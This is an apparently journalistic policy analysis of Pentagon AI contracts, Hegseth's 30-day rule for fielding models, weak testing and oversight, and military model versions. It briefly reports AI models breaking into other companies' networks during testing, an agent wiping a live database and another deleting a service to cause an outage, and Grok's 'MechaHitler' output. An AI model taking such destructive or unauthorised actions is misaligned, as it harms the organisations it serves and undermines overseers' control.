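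The published passages, however, do not give the Pentagon the right to delay a launch after a warning, or require the developer to fix problems it predicts. The task is meant to prepare the Pentagon for new models, and a forecast can do that even if the developer launches the model unchanged.

Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, doubts that the forecasts are worth much. She told The Intercept that those published so far offer little evidence and emphasize risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She considers it a conflict of interest for a company to report on the risks of its own products and would prefer independent assessment. She also questioned whether the developers were fit to help design safeguards, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

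If Khlaaf is right about the arms-race emphasis, risk forecasting could even encourage haste, because a forecast that a rival country will soon have a dangerous ability can be used to argue for getting there first. Her conflict-of-interest objection is hard to answer while nobody outside the companies and the Pentagon can read the forecasts. Still, the developers know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, and an independent assessor would need their cooperation to make useful forecasts about them.

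The briefings on the Pentagon's buying plans seem more likely to change a launch date than the developer's own forecasts. A developer could lose a sale by ignoring the briefings, but the published text includes no penalty for ignoring its own forecast.

The agreements may not require much testing either. DefenseScoop noted in 2025 that some experimental and research contracts do not require formal testing and evaluation or risk assessments. Khlaaf considered such checks essential for these awards and argued that the four companies' commercial models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military work. If the Pentagon did not require these checks, the contracts did not reduce the developers' own testing or give them a reason to do more.

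### Amendments and embedded engineers

OpenAI's agreement changed twice in February 2026. On 6 February OpenAI and the government signed a document accepting an expanded version numbered P00003. On 27 February OpenAI signed the update that opened classified networks to its models. A delivery date would most likely appear in these later documents, which also have the most important gaps.

| Part of the agreements | What the public can see | What remains hidden |
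|---|---|---|
| Work added to the original agreements | That the Pentagon added it | The descriptions |
| OpenAI's task of testing "Mission Models", 27 February version | The heading | All of the text |
| "System Oversight" in OpenAI's 27 February version | The heading | All of the text |
| Classified-network agreements with Google and xAI | Nothing as of September 2026 | The documents, which the government had yet to hand over |

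The disputed P00003 document describes the testing task as work on "national security problem sets", without explaining what the problems are. The title suggests that OpenAI tests and improves models meant for the Pentagon, which would be extra testing on top of what it does for the public. But the hidden text could also contain a schedule for delivering those models. Outsiders also can't tell whether "System Oversight" gives the Pentagon a say over updates, which might slow them down, or only explains who watches the system once it is running. None of the Google and xAI papers that The Intercept received has an oversight section, but the missing classified-network agreements might.

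OpenAI published some of the February terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), including a clause that requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. This is the clearest testing requirement in the published text. It applies to the military's use of the model, so the Pentagon could comply fully even if OpenAI had released the model to the public too hastily.

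The company also wrote that it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the filters and monitoring around the model, and that it will not supply models without safety training. That would protect it from an order to strip out safeguards. However, the phrase comes from OpenAI's own description and does not appear in the clauses it quoted. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* credited the company with publishing more terms on 2 March, but said the public needed more information before it could trust the safeguards.

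OpenAI says it had earlier stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. If so, at least one developer has delayed a defense deployment on safety grounds and still got the contract later. The delay concerned military deployment, though, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would delay a public launch.

The 27 February amendment also places OpenAI engineers inside the military to help staff install and use the system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which run American military operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. OpenAI says these engineers have security clearances and that cleared safety researchers will also be involved.

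Embedded engineers could become a steady source of feature requests. An engineer who spends months with a unit learns which missing features frustrate its members and can tell the colleagues who build the product directly. Those requests are harder to ignore than a briefing at headquarters. But the same engineer also sees the model fail in practice and can report that it isn't ready. The amendment's visible text gives the engineers a support role and no power over the launch schedule.

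Events after the signings give little sign that the agreements set strict delivery dates. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials signed an agreement around December 2025 to put xAI's tool on GenAI.mil, but Grok arrived only at the end of August 2026. If the agreements did contain delivery dates, the dates were generous, missing them had little consequence, or the Pentagon's own security work delayed the installation.

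## The 30-day rule and the Pentagon's own checks

The published contract passages set no deadline for delivering a new model, but Hegseth did. On 9 January 2026 he sent the Pentagon's senior leaders the Department of War's AI strategy, a six-page memo that told CDAO to get the latest models to military users within 30 days of public release. Because the 30 days start when the developer releases the model, and Pentagon staff have to meet the deadline, a developer gains nothing under the rule by releasing sooner. The developer may, however, start the government's security work earlier, while its own safety tests are still running. The Pentagon's reviewers have the most reason to hurry, and on the public record they have mostly missed the deadline by weeks or months.

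### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth complained that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told CDAO to agree on a delivery schedule with the AI companies and made the 30-day target "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition". Because the criterion covers future purchases, it matters less for the four prototype agreements of 2025 than for the production contracts that might follow them, and those are the contracts large enough to affect a launch.

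The memo's other primary criterion is "model objectivity", by which Hegseth meant freedom from ideological tuning. Neither criterion concerns how thoroughly a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities. Hegseth also didn't explain how buyers should weigh the two, or what should happen to a company whose model arrives after 45 days.

The Secretary ranked slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" but did not estimate either. In practice, this gives officials who have doubts about a model a reason to approve it, because they can cite the memo if it turns out to be flawed but will have to explain the delay if they hold back a good one.

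Hegseth then listed the areas in which he wanted "blockers" removed, including data sharing, authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The wording doesn't make it entirely clear whether he saw testing as a blocker or wanted to remove whatever delays it. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he meant the testing rules themselves. He told officials to approach trade-offs between risks as if the country were at war.

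To enforce this, he had Emil Michael's research and engineering office set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, meaning rules the Pentagon wrote for itself. The board can't waive federal laws, such as the requirement for realistic operational tests of major weapons programs before full production. But Congress has passed few laws about office chatbots. The federal information security law requires agencies to protect their systems and leaves most of the detail to them, so the board could in principle waive many of the checks on GenAI.mil.

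Officials will also face the pressure through their monthly reports. CDAO has to track "deployment velocity" for seven showcase projects, including GenAI.mil and two projects on agents. It also has to rank a longer list of AI projects by speed and impact, but Hegseth did not ask for a similar ranking by reliability.

### Which way the rule pushes a developer

If a developer plans to release a model on 1 June, the Pentagon's deadline is 1 July. If the developer's testers ask for two more weeks, the release moves to 15 June and the deadline moves to 15 July. So in the simple model of testing time, the rule adds no penalty for a day's delay, however much the Pentagon's business is worth.

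Delaying a model's public release can even make the deadline easier to meet. Suppose the government version takes 56 days to prepare, and the work can begin only once the model is final. A developer that releases the model on the day it is final will miss the deadline by 26 days. It could comply by delaying the public release by 26 days, and use that time for more tests. But developers in a close race are unlikely to do this. If each day's delay costs OpenAI $10.9 million, the middle case in the earlier estimates, 26 days would cost $283 million, more than the ceiling of its prototype agreement.

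The cheaper way to comply is to start the government version before the model is final, but this could affect safety testing. The two jobs would overlap and may need some of the same security engineers. Late changes to the model would also mean redoing government work. If testers found a week before launch that the model gives too much help with cyberattacks, and the proper fix was more training, the developer would have to repeat part of that work and might miss the 30 days. It would then have a reason to cover the problem with a filter instead. But government security staff who see a model before its release may find faults that the developer missed.

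The rule's effect on how often developers release is mixed. Hegseth wants "rapid model updates", and a buyer under orders to get the latest model will tend to favor whichever company has just launched one. But every release also starts another 30-day deadline. If a developer releases a model every 90 days and the Pentagon takes 56 days to install it, military users are a version behind 62 percent of the time. If installation takes 30 days, they are behind a third of the time. Small updates that run in an environment the Pentagon has already approved are the easiest to deliver on time, so the rule probably encourages more of them, and frequent updates may each get less testing.

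The effect of the 30-day rule depends heavily on what counts as "public release", which Hegseth did not define. Developers often launch a model as a preview weeks or months before they declare it finished. If a preview does not start the 30 days, a developer can get more time by continuing to call the model a preview.

Fixed calendar dates would put more pressure on a developer, because they don't move when a launch slips. The memo required the showcase projects to hold their first demonstrations within six months, by 9 July 2026. A developer that wanted its next model in a demonstration would have had a reason to finish it by then. But most of the projects could presumably have used a model already on sale, as GenAI.mil did.

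### The steps between public release and military use

Commercial customers can use a new model within minutes of its launch, but the Pentagon has to put it somewhere secure first. A defense official told Nextgov that a model handling controlled unclassified information (sensitive material that isn't classified) has to run in an environment separate from the commercial version. A former official who had worked on such tests called the preparation "arduous". Staff have to find the computers, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will draw on, and predict what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

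The environment also needs a security rating. The Pentagon's Impact Levels for cloud services start at 2, for public information. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, and Level 6 covers secret information. GenAI.mil operates at Level 5. A model that moves from there to a secret network must repeat much of the process on separate equipment.

Next, an official grants the authorization to operate and thereby accepts the remaining risk. Hegseth wants offices to honor one another's authorizations, so that a system the Navy has approved, for example, does not have to start over with the Army.

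Test and evaluation should show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. People can easily mistake a security approval for that evidence. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* pointed out that Level 5 approval covers the environment and the information in it, and does not establish which model is more accurate or better suited to a task. When the Department of War launched GenAI.mil, it said Gemini's outputs would be reliable because the model checks them against Google Search. That feature is useful, but testers would still have to measure how often the answers are wrong.

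| Step | What it settles | What the January memo changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Whether a secure place exists to run the model | More money for computing power and data centers |
| Impact Level rating | Whether that place is secure enough for the data | The board may waive requirements that are not law |
| Authorization to operate | Whether an official accepts the remaining risk | Offices should accept one another's approvals quickly |
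| Test and evaluation | Whether the model does the job well enough | Hegseth wants blockers removed; the board may waive requirements that are not law |

The memo can shorten the paperwork and testing much more easily than the hosting, which seems to be the slowest part. Officials can quickly waive a review, but they still need a secure data center to host the model. If the Pentagon comes under real pressure to meet the 30-day deadline, evaluation is therefore the step it is most likely to shorten or skip.

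Developers can speed up hosting by redesigning their cloud services, as Google has. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, said in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) that Google's products are accredited faster because it separates government users with software, while competitors use physically separate data centers. Google was already promoting its speed before Hegseth's memo. When the portal opened in December 2025, Google Cloud (2025) attributed its selection partly to the Pentagon's "mandate for speed". Google is competing on speed for a defense customer, but it gains that speed through cloud engineering after the model is finished, and it could have tested the model for as long as it liked beforehand.

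### How long the models took

| Model on GenAI.mil | Public release | Promised date | Date it went live | Gap after public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government, first version | Version not named | None | 9 December 2025 | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | December 2025 | None | Late April 2026 | About four months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | None | Late April 2026 | Eight weeks |
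| ChatGPT Mil | Version not named | "Early July" 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Unknown |
| Grok for Government | Version not named | "Early 2026" | 31 August 2026 | Unknown |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best test of the rule because it came out after the memo and its commercial and military release dates are both public. Dahut boasted that military users got it "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers", which is nearly twice the time Hegseth allowed. Those users had already been trying a preview for several weeks, so on a generous count that includes the preview, Google and the Pentagon may have come close to 30 days. Salcedo (2026), in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, reported that the smaller Gemini 3.0 Flash arrived at the same time, though Google had released it before the memo.

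ChatGPT took much longer to reach the portal. OpenAI announced on 9 February that it was coming, but an article on the website of JTNC, the military's tactical networking center, noted that the Pentagon had given no date. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026) reported that an OpenAI manager, Mohammed Husain, forecast on 16 June that it would launch in early July. ChatGPT went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks after Husain's date.

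Outsiders can't tell whether the 30-day rule was broken in that case, because the Department of War did not name the model version in its launch notice. If it was GPT-5.6, which OpenAI planned to release on 9 July, the gap was 53 days. If it was GPT-5.5, which was already on Amazon's cloud in early June, the gap was at least twelve weeks. Civilian federal agencies could use an OpenAI model through Amazon's government cloud that month, so the model was ready for at least some government users well before the portal could offer it.

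Grok's delay is the longest. When it announced the deal in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, the Pentagon promised that the model would arrive "soon". The target was early 2026, and in January Hegseth spoke of having it running by the end of the month. It appeared in the portal on 31 August, more than a year after the original contract, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026) noted. The product now belongs to a company called Starshield AI, and the Department of War again did not name the version.

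Dates for classified networks are scarcer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on its June 2026 memorandum mentions the May agreements for those networks but doesn't say when any of the models became usable there.

In July, after OpenAI missed its date but before the two launches, CDAO chief Cameron Stanley was still telling reporters that new models were on the way (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal despite the delays, so neither company lost its place by being late. A developer watching this would have little reason to reorganize its testing around the rule.

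The government can also delay a public release, in which case the 30-day period starts later. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for weeks after US officials raised concerns about cybersecurity risks, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

### What the Pentagon checked before the 2025 awards

In the summer of 2025, DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done before making the four awards to check whether the models could be trusted for military work. An official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" as part of the prototype work and follow security policies, and that it used "risk management practices". The official did not describe any test done before the awards and would not answer follow-up questions.

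Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called this a missed opportunity. He was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of CDAO. He thought the official could simply have said that the Pentagon would work with the companies on testing. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because the government could then examine the models much more closely. Anthropic said it does not share its weights. The other three did not respond to the site's questions.

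Awarding first and testing later is defensible, because a prototype agreement exists to try something out and $2 million buys a small trial. Shanahan accepted experiments too, but he said that anyone using the models for real operations needs confidence in them, which should come from both the companies' test results and the government's own tests.

xAI's award shows how little a public failure counted at that stage. Days before CDAO announced it, Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf blamed a change that xAI's own staff had made to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Such a change takes minutes and leaves the underlying model as it was, so a one-time approval of the model would not catch it. The incident did not stop the award. It may have had something to do with the thirteen months that Grok then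 took to reach GenAI.mil, though neither xAI nor the Pentagon has given that as a reason.

The Pentagon has also reduced its capacity to test. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. *MIT Technology Review* put its previous staff at 94. Congress created the office in 1983 to check independently whether military systems work in realistic conditions. Hegseth said it had taken on redundant work that the law did not require, and the Pentagon expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The office concentrates on major weapons programs, so the loss probably matters less for a chatbot that drafts travel claims than for weapons that contain AI. But the Pentagon would also look there for experts if it wanted an opinion on a frontier model from someone other than the developer.

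### Developers' thresholds and military standards

Khlaaf developed her criticism with Sarah Myers West, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They start from the risk threshold, the amount of risk a society will tolerate from a technology. The thresholds used in nuclear power and defense date from the Cold War, when governments decided how likely a serious failure could be and required evidence that a system stayed below that level. Governments have not yet agreed on such thresholds for AI.

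Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers and AI safety organizations have filled the gap with their own thresholds. Under a safety framework, a developer typically checks whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. A military safety engineer would ask how often the system fails at its assigned task and what happens when it does. A model can pass the developer's test and still misread one satellite image in twenty. Khlaaf and Myers West also say that the industry has borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering while dropping its methods, which they call "safety revisionism". They argue that talk of an AI arms race then lowers every threshold by making delay look like the greatest danger. Hegseth's ranking of slowness and alignment, published nine months later, closely fits their description.

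If they are right, the Pentagon requires far less of AI developers than of its other suppliers. A supplier of aircraft software must provide safety evidence before the military will use the software in flight, but an AI developer can sell to the Pentagon based on its own system card.

There are two good replies. First, developers' frameworks cover dangers that older standards never dealt with, such as a system teaching its user to make a pathogen, so the military arguably needs both kinds of test. Second, most of what happens on GenAI.mil is paperwork, and OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use the portal's models for combat. On the second point, Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that errors in administrative work can build up and find their way into intelligence and decisions. The test results that could show how often this happens are not public.

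The argument for speed that Pentagon officials use most is the race with China. It is also their least convincing, since an office chatbot does little to decide that race. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov that China has "a really tight collaboration" between government and industry, and that American officials therefore need to work closely with the developers. In September 2026, as calls for a slowdown in AI development spread, the department's top AI officer answered that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

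A better argument is that old models are risky too. Hegseth wrote that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If a new model makes fewer mistakes and is harder to trick than the one it replaces, each month of review keeps staff on the worse model. This holds for most upgrades, though a new model can also have abilities that nobody yet knows how to control.

Delay also drives people to tools that nobody has checked. In 2025, Shanahan was sure that Pentagon staff were already using commercial models without permission. Slow approval does not protect data that an impatient analyst has pasted into a personal account. Emil Michael had promised in January to match the industry's pace, but in The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* he described the department's aim more modestly, as catching up with "what's basic in the commercial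 world".

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Drug reviews provide good evidence of what happens when a government reviewer has a deadline. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency aims to finish most reviews within a set time, originally twelve months for an ordinary application and six for an urgent one.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effects of the FDA's review deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They first looked at when the FDA approved every new kind of drug from 1950 to 2005, and found that after the deadlines were introduced, approvals bunched up in the weeks before them. Then, among drugs submitted since January 1993, they compared those approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved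 at any other time.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

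The intervals are very wide because withdrawals and new warnings are rare, so a few drugs more or fewer would change the numbers a great deal. FDA staff soon argued in a letter to the journal that the data contained errors, and that the differences were no longer statistically significant once they had corrected them. Carpenter's team made corrections and stood by its conclusion.

A deeper objection is that the deadline may not have caused the problems. Reviewers settle easy cases early and argue about the hard ones until time runs out, so drugs with doubtful safety would pile up before a deadline even if nobody rushed. In a 2012 paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline, and records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines had cut into the final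 stage of deliberation. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no sign in 2008 that faster reviews in general had harmed patients. The two findings are compatible, since a well-staffed agency can work faster without harm and still make poor decisions in the last week before a deadline. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021) found a similar pattern with informal deadlines. Approvals around the world surge in December and at the ends of months, and drugs approved then have more serious side effects.

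The drug deadlines, like the 30-day rule, put pressure on the reviewer, so the comparison supports a worry about the quality of the Pentagon's checks. It is much weaker evidence about the developers, who would be in the position of the drug companies. The FDA also mostly met its deadlines, and the bunching came from people working to meet them. The Pentagon took eight weeks over Gemini 3.1 Pro and far longer over the others, so there is no sign yet of reviewers squeezing their work into 30 days. The risk of rushed checks would grow if Hegseth started to enforce the rule, particularly with fewer testers and a board that can waive requirements.

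A drug also stays off the market until the FDA approves it, whereas the public is already using a model when the Pentagon's 30-day period begins. Reviewers can learn from that public use, and a shorter wait would give them less of it to study.

### The June 2026 memorandum

In June 2026 President Trump extended the push for speed beyond the Pentagon with a memorandum covering all agencies that work on national security. According to the White House, it orders the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several vendors. It also calls for new high-security computing facilities, which would ease the hosting problem that the January memo could do little about.

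The published summary gives no number of days and does not cover when developers should release models to the public. Its main effect on developers may come from the number of vendors. When the Pentagon relied on one supplier for a task, it had to wait for that supplier's next model. With several suppliers' models installed, staff can switch to the newest, and a developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose users to one that did not. Officials, however, say they want several vendors to avoid depending on any one of them.

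The memorandum replaced one that President Biden signed in October 2024. Biden's memorandum directed the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release, to see whether they threatened national security. Trump's order of 2 June asks developers to accept similar tests. The White House says the new memorandum requires agencies to ensure that the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable", but doesn't explain how to measure this.

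Another provision could work against the 30-day rule. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on. This presumably grew out of the quarrel with Anthropic and the fear that a supplier might switch off a model during an operation. Read literally, the provision also covers improvements, so a developer that finds a dangerous flaw after release could fix the public version the same day but might need the Pentagon's permission to fix the military one.

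## Agents and military versions of the models

The timing of agent releases doesn't fit the idea that defense demand speeds up releases. Agents are the feature it would be most likely to bring forward, because CDAO made the 2025 awards to develop "agentic AI workflows". But all four developers had released agents before they signed, and in 2026 Pentagon staff were still waiting for features that the public had been using for a year or more. Defense customers have had more influence on separate military versions of the models, at least one of which refuses fewer requests than its public counterpart.

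### Commercial agents and the awards

The table lists the developers' main early agents alongside the date of each developer's award. Most of the agents began as previews or beta versions, which companies offer before they consider a product finished.

| Developer | Product | What it does | Public release | Timing relative to the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Computer use | Operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard | 22 October 2024 | 265 days before |
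| Anthropic | Claude Code | Writes and edits software | 24 February 2025 | 140 days before |
| OpenAI | Operator | Carries out tasks on websites | 23 January 2025 | 144 days before |
| OpenAI | Codex | Writes and edits software | 16 May 2025 | 31 days before |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Browses, does research and edits files | 17 July 2025 | 31 days after |
| Google | Jules | Writes and edits software | 20 May 2025 | 55 days before |
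| xAI | DeepSearch | Researches questions on the web | February 2025 | About five months before |
| xAI | Grok Code Fast 1 | Powers coding agents | 28 August 2025 | 45 days after |

Only two of these came out after the award. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent a month after its award, far too soon to have built it from scratch for the Pentagon. The product mostly combined Operator with deep research, a tool for writing reports from web sources that OpenAI had launched in February 2025. xAI released its coding model six weeks after its award, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already been offering coding agents for months, and xAI had an obvious commercial reason to catch up.

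The award date is a late starting point, because companies talk to a customer before they sign a contract. Anthropic's federal work goes back to 2024, so the company could have had the military in mind when it designed its first agents. But the products seem to have been designed for other customers. OpenAI demonstrated Operator by having it order groceries and book restaurant tables, and Claude Code is a tool for programmers.

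The Pentagon could still have sped up the release of later features. If it did, some of them should have reached military users before everyone else, or at least at the same time.

### Agent Network and Enterprise Agents

Two of the seven showcase projects in Hegseth's January 2026 memo are for AI agents. Agent Network covers battle management and decision support, and Enterprise Agents covers office work.

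The Pentagon announced Agent Network in June 2026, shortly before the memo's July deadline for first demonstrations. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". They do not select or strike targets themselves. CDAO is developing the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The department called this a launch but promised testing "throughout development and fielding", so the work was evidently unfinished. The department did not mention any commander who had used the system.

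The contractors it named were Palantir and Lumbra, which makes software that coordinates agents. It named none of the four frontier AI developers. An agent is a model plus the software that connects it to tools and data, and a company other than the model's developer can write that software. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the targeting platform on which Agent Network builds, already works this way. In September Emil Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them better than Anthropic's models. So the Pentagon can get a new battlefield agent without OpenAI or xAI releasing anything new.

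Some outsiders doubt that agents are ready for this. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. Sikka argued in July 2025 that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), so it will make things up if a task needs more computation than its tokens supply. This does limit short answers, but an agent can get around much of the problem by using more tokens and by writing and running ordinary programs. Agents have also become far better at long tasks since Sikka wrote.

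By contrast, Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon and was more concerned about capable agents that nobody supervises, such as one that wiped a company's live database. The pressure to field Agent Network quickly could make such accidents more likely, but that pressure falls mainly on CDAO, Palantir and Lumbra.

Enterprise Agents is harder to trace. Its first product may be Agent Designer, a Google tool that the Pentagon added to GenAI.mil in March 2026, although Google didn't mention Enterprise Agents when it announced the tool.

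### What Pentagon staff could build

Agent Designer lets people without programming skills describe an agent in ordinary language. In Google's announcement, *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026) suggested using it to draft award submissions or break a project into a checklist. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* also suggested using it for after-action reports and financial analysis. Google had introduced a no-code tool of the same name for business customers in April 2025, eleven months before the Pentagon got its version.

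Staff adopted it quickly. By mid-April they had built more than 103,000 agents and used them 1.1 million times, or only about eleven times per agent, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That total covered less than five weeks, an average of more than 220,000 uses a week. The Pentagon official who supplied the figures put the current rate at about 180,000, so initial interest had probably faded a little. The number of agents grew to the hundreds of thousands by June, according to CDAO.

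Part of this demand came from leadership. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said that staff were "pressurized to use it". The department had lost many experienced people through a resignation program, and the war with Iran had added to the work of those who remained. The Pentagon had strong reasons to want agents, but Google met the demand with a product it was already selling.

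All this building seems to conflict with the account of the official who complained to Vincent in September about having no way to build agents. CDAO's trainers had taught sailors to build them two months earlier. The two accounts are probably compatible, because people use the word "agent" for very different things.

Silas Schaeffer, a training designer who works as a contractor for the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, described the tool's limits in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. Schaeffer built an agent that wrote a news briefing every morning, but it could not email the briefing to anyone, even Schaeffer. The tool could use public sources and uploaded files but could not access email or SharePoint, where offices keep shared documents. Schaeffer thought it worked largely as a customizable chatbot. The official in September also complained about this gap, wanted AI inside the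 inbox, and compared government systems with Claude at home.

They disagree on one detail. The official said that GenAI.mil had no API access, which would let other software use the models. Schaeffer said the portal had recently gained an API that often failed to connect. Perhaps only some staff had access to it, or perhaps it worked too badly for the official to count it.

These limits also make the agents safer. Breaking Defense described an Amazon agent that reportedly deleted a software service in order to upgrade it, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent that can't reach internal files or send email has far fewer ways to do such damage. One Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that governing every agent staff build would be nearly impossible. Restricting what the agents can access is an easier alternative to testing each one, whether or not the Pentagon intended it that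 way. The restriction will matter more if agents move to secret networks, as Michael said they would in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026).

ChatGPT and Grok did little to close the gap when they reached the portal at the end of August 2026. ChatGPT Mil opened with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, chatbots that a user sets up with instructions and documents. Ordinary customers had been able to use custom GPTs since November 2023. The Department of War said more features would follow. Grok for Government came with several reasoning modes, saved projects and "reusable playbooks", according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Neither list includes an agent that can operate a computer or work through a software project, though OpenAI had won its award more than fourteen months earlier. Staff on classified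 networks may have had more features, but much less is public about those networks.

### What makes a model military

A "military version" of a model may be the public model running unchanged on secure servers, the same model with different filters and standing instructions, or a model that has been trained further. Of the three, the further-trained model most needs a new round of safety tests, because the training can unintentionally weaken its safeguards.

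| Version | Training | Refusals | Features | Separate testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Anthropic built it using feedback from national security customers | Fewer when the material is classified | Better with intelligence documents, relevant languages and cybersecurity data | Anthropic claims the same safety testing as for its other models |
| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI calls it custom but has not described any extra training | OpenAI says its safeguards support "all lawful uses" | Fewer than the public ChatGPT at launch | Government security checks; OpenAI's announcement mentions no separate safety tests |
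| OpenAI "mission models" | For national security uses, according to a disputed contract document | "Minimal", according to the same document | Unknown | A contract heading promises testing, but the government redacted the details |

Claude Gov is the clearest case of a model that differs from the public one. It was already running on classified systems when Anthropic announced it on 6 June 2025, more than five weeks before the Pentagon award. Its lower refusal rate makes sense because intelligence analysts handle secret documents every day, while someone who pastes one into a public chatbot may be leaking it.

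Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) includes the assurance about testing but no test results, so outsiders can't check how the extra work affected the model's other safeguards. The product seems to have sold well. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) over its supply chain designation, Anthropic said that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

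ChatGPT Mil may differ much less from the public product. A defense official told Nextgov that engineers had made it "separate from the commercial model", but the official was explaining why sensitive data needs its own environment and may not have meant that OpenAI had retrained the model. The portal's users would have little need for a more permissive model, because models rarely refuse routine office tasks. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with the uses at OpenAI, who said that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and mostly routine, such as personnel files, logistics and contracting.

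### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The public knows least about the mission models, and almost everything known about them comes from the disputed P00003 document that The Intercept obtained. It defines them as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines.

The Intercept had good reasons to treat this as the final text. None of the papers it received was marked as a draft, and the Pentagon's lawyer at first confirmed that the version with the refusal clause was the signed one.

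The lawyer withdrew that answer hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, then suggested that the document might be a draft and blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing". Tiedeman promised to explain fully how officials had released the wrong paper and to look into sharing the right one, but stopped answering. The lawyer eventually promised the correct version but gave no definite date.

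OpenAI and the Pentagon have both denied that the clause is in their contract. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company had never agreed to language requiring minimal refusal rates. Evans said the document appeared to be a draft that the Pentagon proposed, and that the department removed the phrase when OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, speaking for the Pentagon, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's denial is narrower than Evans's, because "active" could leave out an earlier version that OpenAI's update of 27 February replaced.

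The February update would help settle the matter, but the government redacted its text on mission models, including any definition of them. The released P00003 doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the models to stop refusing. When The Intercept reported the dispute in September, neither side had produced the version of P00003 that they say they signed.

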